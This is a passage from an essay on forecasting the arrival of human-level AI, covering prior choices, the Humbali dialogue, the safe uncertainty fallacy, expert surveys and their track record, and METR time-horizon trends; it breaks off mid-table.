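A forecaster with no idea when human-level AI will arrive might want to treat all dates alike. The forecaster would have to pick a longest possible wait because, as another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out, nobody can spread probability evenly over an endless future. The forecaster would also have to decide what "alike" means. One option is to make every year equally likely. Another is to make ranges equally likely when their endpoints have the same ratio, so that a wait of 1 to 10 years has the same chance as a wait of 10 to 100. The table shows the chance of arrival within ten years under each option.

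| Possible waits | Every year equally likely | Every ratio equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 years | 9% | 50% |
| 1 to 1,000 years | 0.9% | 33% |
| 1 to 10,000 years | 0.09% | 25% |

Either column could seem to represent total ignorance, but the two differ by a factor of more than five in the first row and nearly 300 in the last.

Lindy's Law still has the problem, because its estimate depends on the start date we choose. AI research began 70 years ago, in 1956, which gives a 10/(70 + 10), or 12.5%, chance of human-level AI in the next ten years. But people have gone at least 50,000 years without building it, and starting from then gives 0.02%. Davidson's semi-informative priors narrow the choice by using evidence about how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded.

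So "nobody knows" can't justify 14%, or 0.02%, or any other figure until someone adds information about AI.

### Humbali

Some people treat uncertainty as a reason to expect AI later. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky gave this view to an invented character, Humbali. Yudkowsky expected human-level AI well before 2050, the median in Cotra's report. Humbali points out that an earlier forecast puts more probability on each year and so has lower entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Since Yudkowsky might be wrong, Humbali says, he should move towards higher entropy and therefore a later median.

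Yudkowsky answers that the same argument would favor a median of 50,000 years, which has even higher entropy. But that median would imply about 99% confidence that nobody will build human-level AI in the next thousand years, and even Humbali admits that this would be overconfident. Humbali then proposes a median of about 30 years as the most uncertain view anyone could hold, because a later median would mean that AI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one would mean that it probably will. Humbali is now presenting his own forecast as the one everybody else should fall back on when in doubt.

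The lognormal distribution makes the mistake visible. If we measure the wait in years, its entropy is

ln m + ln σ + a constant,

so doubling the median raises the entropy even when the spread stays the same. If we measure the logarithm of the wait instead, the term ln m disappears and only the spread matters. Humbali's rule pushes dates later because he counts in years, and nothing about AI makes that the right choice.

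The same objection applies to anyone who thinks uncertainty by itself brings the date closer. Ord's advice to widen the forecast is safer, because it adds probability to both earlier and later dates. Scott Alexander does this with his own early forecast in *My AI Opinions*, keeping some probability for dates after 2045, partly because of "residual uncertainty" about whether he is fundamentally wrong about everything. But anyone who widens a forecast because experts disagree still has to decide which experts count. Humbali, for example, wanted Yudkowsky to defer to the people Humbali happened to respect.

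### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the reasoning that a situation is completely uncertain and will therefore be fine. His 2023 essay *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In it, Alexander writes that people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, going from "nobody knows when" to "not soon".

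Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use foresaw where they would lead. He distrusted long arguments that AI will destroy humanity. He thought destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together, so people who keep arguing about it talk themselves into pessimism. He called the risk a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

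Cowen was writing about danger, not dates, but the reasoning is similar. Alexander looked for a sound version of it by imagining that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The fact that hardly anything ever threatens to kill everyone doesn't show that the ship probably won't, because no such ship has come before and people can choose the comparison that suits them. In the case of AI, an optimist can cite a hundred major inventions that did not wipe out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%, while a pessimist can cite about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%.

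If someone gives the destruction of humanity a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred things the aliens could want, they can lower that figure just by inventing more scenarios. Alexander compares demanding proof of danger before worrying to what some doctors did early in the Covid pandemic. They saw no evidence that the virus spread between people and advised everyone to relax, although they had no evidence that it didn't.

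People reason about timelines in the same ways. They treat the arrival of human-level AI in the next ten years as one possibility among many and conclude that it is unlikely, or they assume it is far off until somebody proves that it is near.

Alexander's alternative is less convincing when applied to dates. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. A forecaster who followed this rule would give 50% each to arrival in the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s, which adds up to 150%. The answer depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities, which is the fault Alexander found with counting scenarios. His broader point still holds, since a forecaster who gives any definite figure should give a reason for it.

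Bouchard, who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2032 below 0.1%, called it extremely unlikely that a new approach could go from its first papers to human-level AI within seven years. A critic on the EA Forum replied that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, so it seemed reasonable to start near even odds, and pointed to how far language models had come since 2018. Bouchard said the judgement was an intuition from watching the field, and noted that about four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights, and the breakthrough in image recognition. These two examples are some evidence about how long new approaches take, but not enough to settle the odds.

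### Fusion, ageing and AI

Nobody knows how hard it would be to cure ageing, either. If ignorance alone justified a 14% chance of success within ten years, it would do so for curing ageing, cheap fusion power and any other unsolved problem. Most people would put the chance of a cure for ageing by 2036 far lower. In the LessWrong thread, one reader thought ageing was unlikely to be solved in the next fifty years, and nobody accused them of overconfidence.

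The contributor's critic had used a similar comparison to argue the opposite. The critic wrote that people could also say nobody knew how hard self-driving cars or AI-made five-minute videos were, but that a median forecast of a hundred years would still be foolish for either. The contributor thought those cases were different because existing programs already drove cars and made images fairly well, and researchers could see what to try next, whereas no program resembled a toddler-level, cat-level or even bee-level version of general intelligence.

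That was a sensible test, but AI now does much better on it than in 2022. One model, Astra, can both carry out long software projects and learn unfamiliar games. People can dispute how general that makes Astra, but it is no longer plausible to claim that no AI system resembles a partial version of human-level AI.

AI differs from ageing in other ways that are relevant to when human-level AI might arrive. Progress in AI is fast and measurable, whereas the longest known human life is still that of a woman who died in 1997 at 122. AI researchers can often test an idea in days, while a trial of whether a drug lengthens human life could take decades. AI also helps with its own development.

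Fusion is a harder comparison. Fusion research has advanced measurably for decades, and physicists can calculate how hot and dense a fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it takes in, while nobody can calculate what AI systems still lack. Both goals are known to be physically possible, since the sun fuses hydrogen and brains think.

Ord develops this doubt in an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. AI keeps going from poor to near-perfect scores on one test after another, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Even if METR's time horizon stays on trend, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to human-level AI. Ord also says that an AI learning to run a café by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. These are good reasons for a later median estimate, but he still could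 not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The evidence on AI therefore supports a higher near-term chance than most people would give a cure for ageing, though it isn't enough to settle on a number. Without such evidence, it is also too easy to keep repeating that human-level AI could be soon because nobody knows when it will arrive. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promoters of AGI benefit from presenting it as both near and distant. Calling it imminent helps them argue for investment and light regulation now, while calling it decades away protects them from complaints that it hasn't arrived.

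A wide forecast hardly changes as years pass without human-level AI. Suppose the forecaster with a median of 50 years and a σ of 1.5 waits ten years and it hasn't arrived. The median wait is then another 55 years, and the chance of arrival within the next ten has risen from 14% to 15%. This forecaster could say "probably not for fifty years, but perhaps soon" for a very long time without being refuted. To make the forecast testable, they would have to predict what AI systems will do in the meantime.

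### Pascal's wager and contingency plans

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 5% chance of human-level AI within ten years. Some critics think preparing for it would be a form of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. The usual objection is that anyone could use the same reasoning to demand anything, by promising or threatening something large enough.

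A simple rule shows where the comparison holds. If p is the chance of the event, L the loss it would cause without preparation, f the fraction of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C the cost, then preparation is worthwhile when

p · f · L > C.

Pascal made L infinite, so any p above zero was enough and evidence about p no longer mattered. If L is finite, p matters a great deal. With p at 5% and f at 10%, preparation is worthwhile if L is more than 200 times the cost of preparing. With p at 0.001%, L would have to be more than a million times that cost.

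Bouchard's critic on the EA Forum described the opposite mistake as Pascal's wager in reverse, in which people refuse to prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance it won't happen. The critic thought that a 10% chance, or even 1%, was often enough to justify work on a serious threat. Yudkowsky rejects arguments from a "tiny chance" and says that people wrongly attribute them to him.

The charge still has some force. Sarma and colleagues warn that the usual case for planning around an early date, that too little preparation is worse than too much, can justify almost any precaution if taken to extremes. Badly designed rules can also do harm, such as protecting large companies from small competitors and discouraging research that nobody will ever know was abandoned. Ord's remark that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths also needs care, because the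 chance that human-level AI arrives soon is separate from the chance that it then kills everyone, and each needs its own evidence.

A modest probability that human-level AI will arrive soon most clearly justifies preparations that are cheap or would be useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues compare them to defence planning for a war over Taiwan, which makes sense even if planners do not think the war is likely. Their examples of such preparations include technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems and track their progress. But strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if human-level AI is likely to arrive early, so officials who impose them should say that they are assuming this and review the assumption as evidence comes in.

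Sarma and colleagues also name developments that should make people revise a long timeline, such as AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. AI has moved towards both thresholds without clearly crossing either, and a government that has no plan for when it crosses them is late in making one.

Google DeepMind has already made plans of this kind. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they chose an "anytime" approach to safety, built mainly on measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. The drawback is that other approaches might offer stronger guarantees, though they might not be ready in time. Yudkowsky gives similar but starker advice, which is to have a policy that works with no more than two years' warning.

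Ord criticizes officials who accept that the date is uncertain and then pick the date they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But he also objects to people who drop every long project because AI might arrive first. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect loses roughly a fifth of its expected value. It is still the better choice if it would do ten times as much good as a quicker project.

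A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Broad Timelines* replied that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. If so, preparing for an early arrival risks less wasted effort than it seems to. Ord recommends that governments give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone warrants, because that is when they will be least prepared.

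## How have experts' forecasts of AI turned out?

Officials who must plan for human-level AI without a forecasting model of their own usually ask experts when to expect it. People who say it is far off also appeal to experts, as Ryan Calo did when he cited an overwhelming scientific consensus. This is a good argument if AI researchers do expect a distant date, have settled reasons for it and have forecast well in the past. We can check the first two conditions against surveys going back to 2016, and the third against forecasts whose dates have passed.

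### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers to two main questions about dates. The researchers asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both targets are harder than human-level AI because they include manual work.

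| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing every task better | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. The same average gives a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation. If we describe these forecasts by a lognormal distribution, the spread σ is very wide, about 1.4 for tasks and 1.5 for occupations. Part of the width comes from disagreement between respondents. Quoting 2047 or 2116 to show that human-level AI almost certainly won't arrive soon leaves out the probability that the same forecast gives to earlier years.

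The forecast date for AI that can do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. It probably surprised many researchers, because those who had expected something like it by then would have had little reason to change their forecasts.

Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, so the sample may have been skewed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risks from AI, that the group paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often than others and expected machine intelligence sooner, so a higher response rate might have made the forecast dates slightly earlier.

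### Every task or every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two questions, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

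Slow adoption by businesses doesn't explain it either, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as also requiring economic deployment, which contradicts that instruction.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And people who got the question about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking hard about a job that is hard to automate could easily lead people to give a later date.

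The answers also depended on how the question was asked. The combined answer for every task was 17 years when the researchers asked how long it would take to reach a 50% probability, and 34 years when they asked for the probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Someone who had worked out when to expect human-level AI would give roughly the same date however the question was asked. Most respondents apparently hadn't done so, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines. Their answers look like guesses made on the spot. Guesses from well-informed people have some value, but neither 2047 nor 2116 is the field's considered belief, and people can too easily cite whichever date suits their argument.

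One response is to pool the two sets of answers, as Adamczewski (2024) did in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In the pooled results, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Pooling is fairer than choosing one question, but it averages the two sets of answers without resolving the inconsistency between them.

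Proven forecasters have also given inconsistent answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. In a later survey of the participants, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

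Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Their answers differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included examples of unlikely events. The examples might affect AI researchers less. Still, if wording can change an estimate that much, a forecast such as a 0.1% chance of human-level AI by 2032 needs more support than intuition.

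### Doubts about scaling, and the newest dates

In a March 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers a question closer to the claim that human-level AI is far off. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

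This is good evidence that most researchers doubted that deep learning was enough, at least in the form they knew. But it isn't evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, because a researcher can think that AI needs a new idea and, like Demis Hassabis, still not expect to wait decades for it. The survey's wording is also vague. On another question, AI Impacts defined "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. If the AAAI's respondents used the words that way, some of the 76% thought scaling had up to a 40% chance of success.

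More recent forecasts of dates come from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In April and May 2026, the organisers asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is close to defining human-level AI as AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

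In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% to remove that assumption gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters' median date, on the same assumption, was slightly earlier, at 2047.

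These figures are the best expert support for saying that human-level AI is probably decades away. But the experts are far from certain of this, since their forecasts give a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039.

*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the same panel's first results, said that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The organisers corrected this after a reader objected that it misreported the question. They had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would vote for each of three scenarios as the closest to what had happened by 2030. A panelist who was quite sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to vote for "rapid".

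### Forecasts that were too slow

Since about 2021, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes an early case in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on contest mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. A year later, the actual scores were so high that the forecasters had considered them very unlikely. The author and other AI experts had also predicted scores that were too low.

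The 2022 tournament repeated the exercise with more people and more questions. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*, shows the probabilities that participants gave to the outcomes that later occurred. The domain experts are the participants who specialised in AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
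|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts had given them 24.6%. Every miss was in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single 2.3% event happening.

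The participants expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but they were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the real figure was about 10,000. So a general bias against new technology can't explain their errors on AI.

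AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports the result from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 respondents. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. A foundation offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

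Few others did much better. The median expert on Tetlock and Karger's panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Many of the forecasts came from the same panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

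| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
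| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's time horizon nearly reached the level experts had forecast for the end of 2026 while their survey was still open. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, with three days of the survey left.

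Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something was six months away, six to 18 months would have been a good estimate. Todd attributes his own errors to progress speeding up in 2024. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

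Not every forecast in the comparison underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI researchers have a longer history of expecting human-level AI too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both forecasts were wrong by decades.

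Extrapolating a trend has also failed. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed early in the twentieth century that coal output kept doubling, and generalized this into a law of acceleration for technology and thought. He calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people had been estimating a real date, later predictions should have given shorter waits, or at least different ones. Experts' predictions also looked much like those of amateurs, and like the predictions that had already failed. Perhaps people favor a wait of about twenty years because it is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that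 few will remember the prediction.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts, without a method, that human-level AI is twenty years away. It gives much less support to the claim that human-level AI is far off. If experts in 1965 and 2012 couldn't tell how far away it was, experts who said "fifty years" couldn't either. The many years of failure to build it are some evidence that it is far off, but Davidson, using little other evidence, still calculated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

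More recent optimists have done badly on narrower questions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both as misses. By September 2026 the site had settled five of the 11 forecasts it follows, and only one of those five had come true.

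The forecast that came true was that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The site logs what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and predictions of slow progress seldom get that much attention. Its grades also ignore how far off a forecast was. One of its misses is a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. A forecast that comes true a year late gets the same grade as Simon's, which was due in 1985.

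Hinton's mistake is the most relevant to human-level AI. He was thinking mainly of reading images, which is only part of a radiologist's work. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will soon do the most impressive part of a job can still be wrong about the job as a whole.

AI researchers in general may once have made similar mistakes. Grace and colleagues repeated 18 questions about particular tasks from their 2016 survey, and by 2023 the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. So had the dates for machines to replace truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. Yet the expected date for machines to do everything moved earlier, which is another sign that researchers do not derive that forecast from their forecasts for particular tasks.

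### Forecasts for 2025

One group got its short-range forecasts nearly right. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with what actually happened. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
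|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

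Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one of the others was too high. The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They predicted about half the companies' actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

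Whether forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress therefore depends on the group. These 421 people expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, which was still more than most of the expert panel expected.

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, who did very slightly better. The two groups disagree partly about what a high benchmark score means. Ege Erdil, for example, can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because he thinks the scores have less to do with automating real work.

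### Too sure in both directions

Overconfidence is sometimes visible before anyone knows the answers. The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked them to answer each with a range they were 90% sure would contain the true value. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest.

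If readers judged their own uncertainty well, about 90% of the ranges should contain the true answer. But the ranges for the programming contest were so narrow and so scattered that at least half of them had to miss the true answer, whatever it turned out to be. Any reader could have guaranteed being right by answering "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on all thirty questions, so it can't be explained by one question that happened to surprise everyone.

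Overconfidence affected both people who thought AGI was about to put everyone out of work and people who thought language models were a fad. For the programming contest, some readers gave an upper limit that existing systems had probably already passed. Others were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

Most of these readers were also nearly certain that the transformer would still dominate in 2027 and highly confident that something else would by 2030. Carlini remarks that three years isn't long for such a change. If the readers are right, the next design as important as the transformer is only a few years away, which would weaken any argument that human-level AI must be decades off because an idea is missing. But they misjudged their own uncertainty so badly that their answers are weak evidence about when that design will arrive.

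### What the record supports

A long-range forecast can be proved wrong before its date only if the event happens sooner than predicted. When researchers say 2054 and the event happens in 2026, the error is immediately clear. If the event were going to happen in 2090, nobody would know the forecast was wrong until 2054 had passed. The long-range forecasts that have already failed are therefore all ones that predicted the event too late. Bold short-range forecasts, like Musk's, mostly fail by predicting it too early.

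For this reason, the mathematics forecast is weaker evidence than it first appears. A forecaster whose median wait for an event is thirty years, with a σ of 1.5, gives it a 3.6% chance of happening within two years. About one in thirty such forecasts should come true that early even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and the AI Impacts surveys asked about dozens of tasks. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date don't have this problem. The benchmark results from the 2022 tournament and from Todd's comparison are less spectacular, but they are better evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

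The same few advances in language models raised scores on mathematics, exams and programming together, so the misses on the four tests are not independent and may amount to little more than one miss. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

We also can't correct a forecast of human-level AI by the size of the errors in other forecasts. Researchers expected to wait about 17 times longer for a famous mathematical result than they actually did. In October 2023, researchers expected to wait 24 years for machines that do every task better than people. Dividing that by 17 would have wrongly put such machines in early 2025. Mathematics turned out to suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for much human work. Epoch AI points out a similar limitation of RE-Bench, whose research problems are tidy and give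 quick feedback, unlike research in a large company's code.

The errors do matter for anyone who predicted a distant date because they expected slow progress. If a researcher put human-level AI in 2060 partly because they expected no AI to win olympiad gold until the 2030s, that part of the reasoning was wrong, and the date should be earlier. The same result changes little for someone like Erdil, who expected high scores all along. People who cite expert surveys can't tell which kind of reasoning led to a date, because the surveys mostly collect dates, not reasons.

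Building AI and forecasting it take different skills, and the 2022 tournament gives some idea of how well people with each skill forecast. AI experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters to the advances AI went on to make. Across all 38 questions that have come due, which also covered energy and weapons, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Neither group was more accurate than a simple rule that continued the current trend, though both easily beat a sample of the educated public. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the rule.

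That result means that anyone who predicts AI is about to stall needs evidence for it, since extrapolating the trend over a few years has been as accurate as asking experts. Henry Adams's calculation shows that the same method can't be relied on over decades. Forecasters can use a trend in test scores to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if they know which score corresponds to it.

So far, accuracy on short-range questions hasn't been a guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between participants' accuracy on the questions already settled and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. It can check again when the next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the few AI experts who answered gave it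 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but will hardly separate the two groups if he hasn't, because both thought he probably wouldn't.

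## Do forecasts of imminent human-level AI meet the same standards?

People who expect human-level AI within a few years usually cite a trend, most often in METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group also publishes definitions, dated probabilities and a model, which few people who say human-level AI is far off have done. But getting from a trend in software tasks to a date for human-level AI takes further steps, and several of them are guesses.

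### What a time horizon measures

The professionals whom METR times have about five years' experience on average, and their tasks are self-contained ones in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. AI agents then make six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for each model:

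P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

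A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR's human testers know nothing about the project beforehand, so an 8-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the code. The 50% success rate is partly an average over tasks that suit AI and tasks that don't. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always completed about a third and always failed another third.

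METR first estimated that AI time horizons double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 revision of its task set, reports that the recent rate under the revised set was about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The November update gave the same rate.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

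Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier than it looks on the chart. But this can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best model's time horizon was already about 50 minutes by then.

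*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer. A forecaster can therefore say that the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially, but not that AI's general ability does.

### From the trend to a date

When METR introduced the measure, Kwa and colleagues noted that fast growth makes errors in the starting point matter less. Even if their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to AI completing software tasks of days or weeks in under a decade. At the current rate, a tenfold error shifts a forecast date by one year. This is a strength of the method, but it protects a forecast only against measurement errors.

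| Step in the forecast | What supports it |
|---|---|
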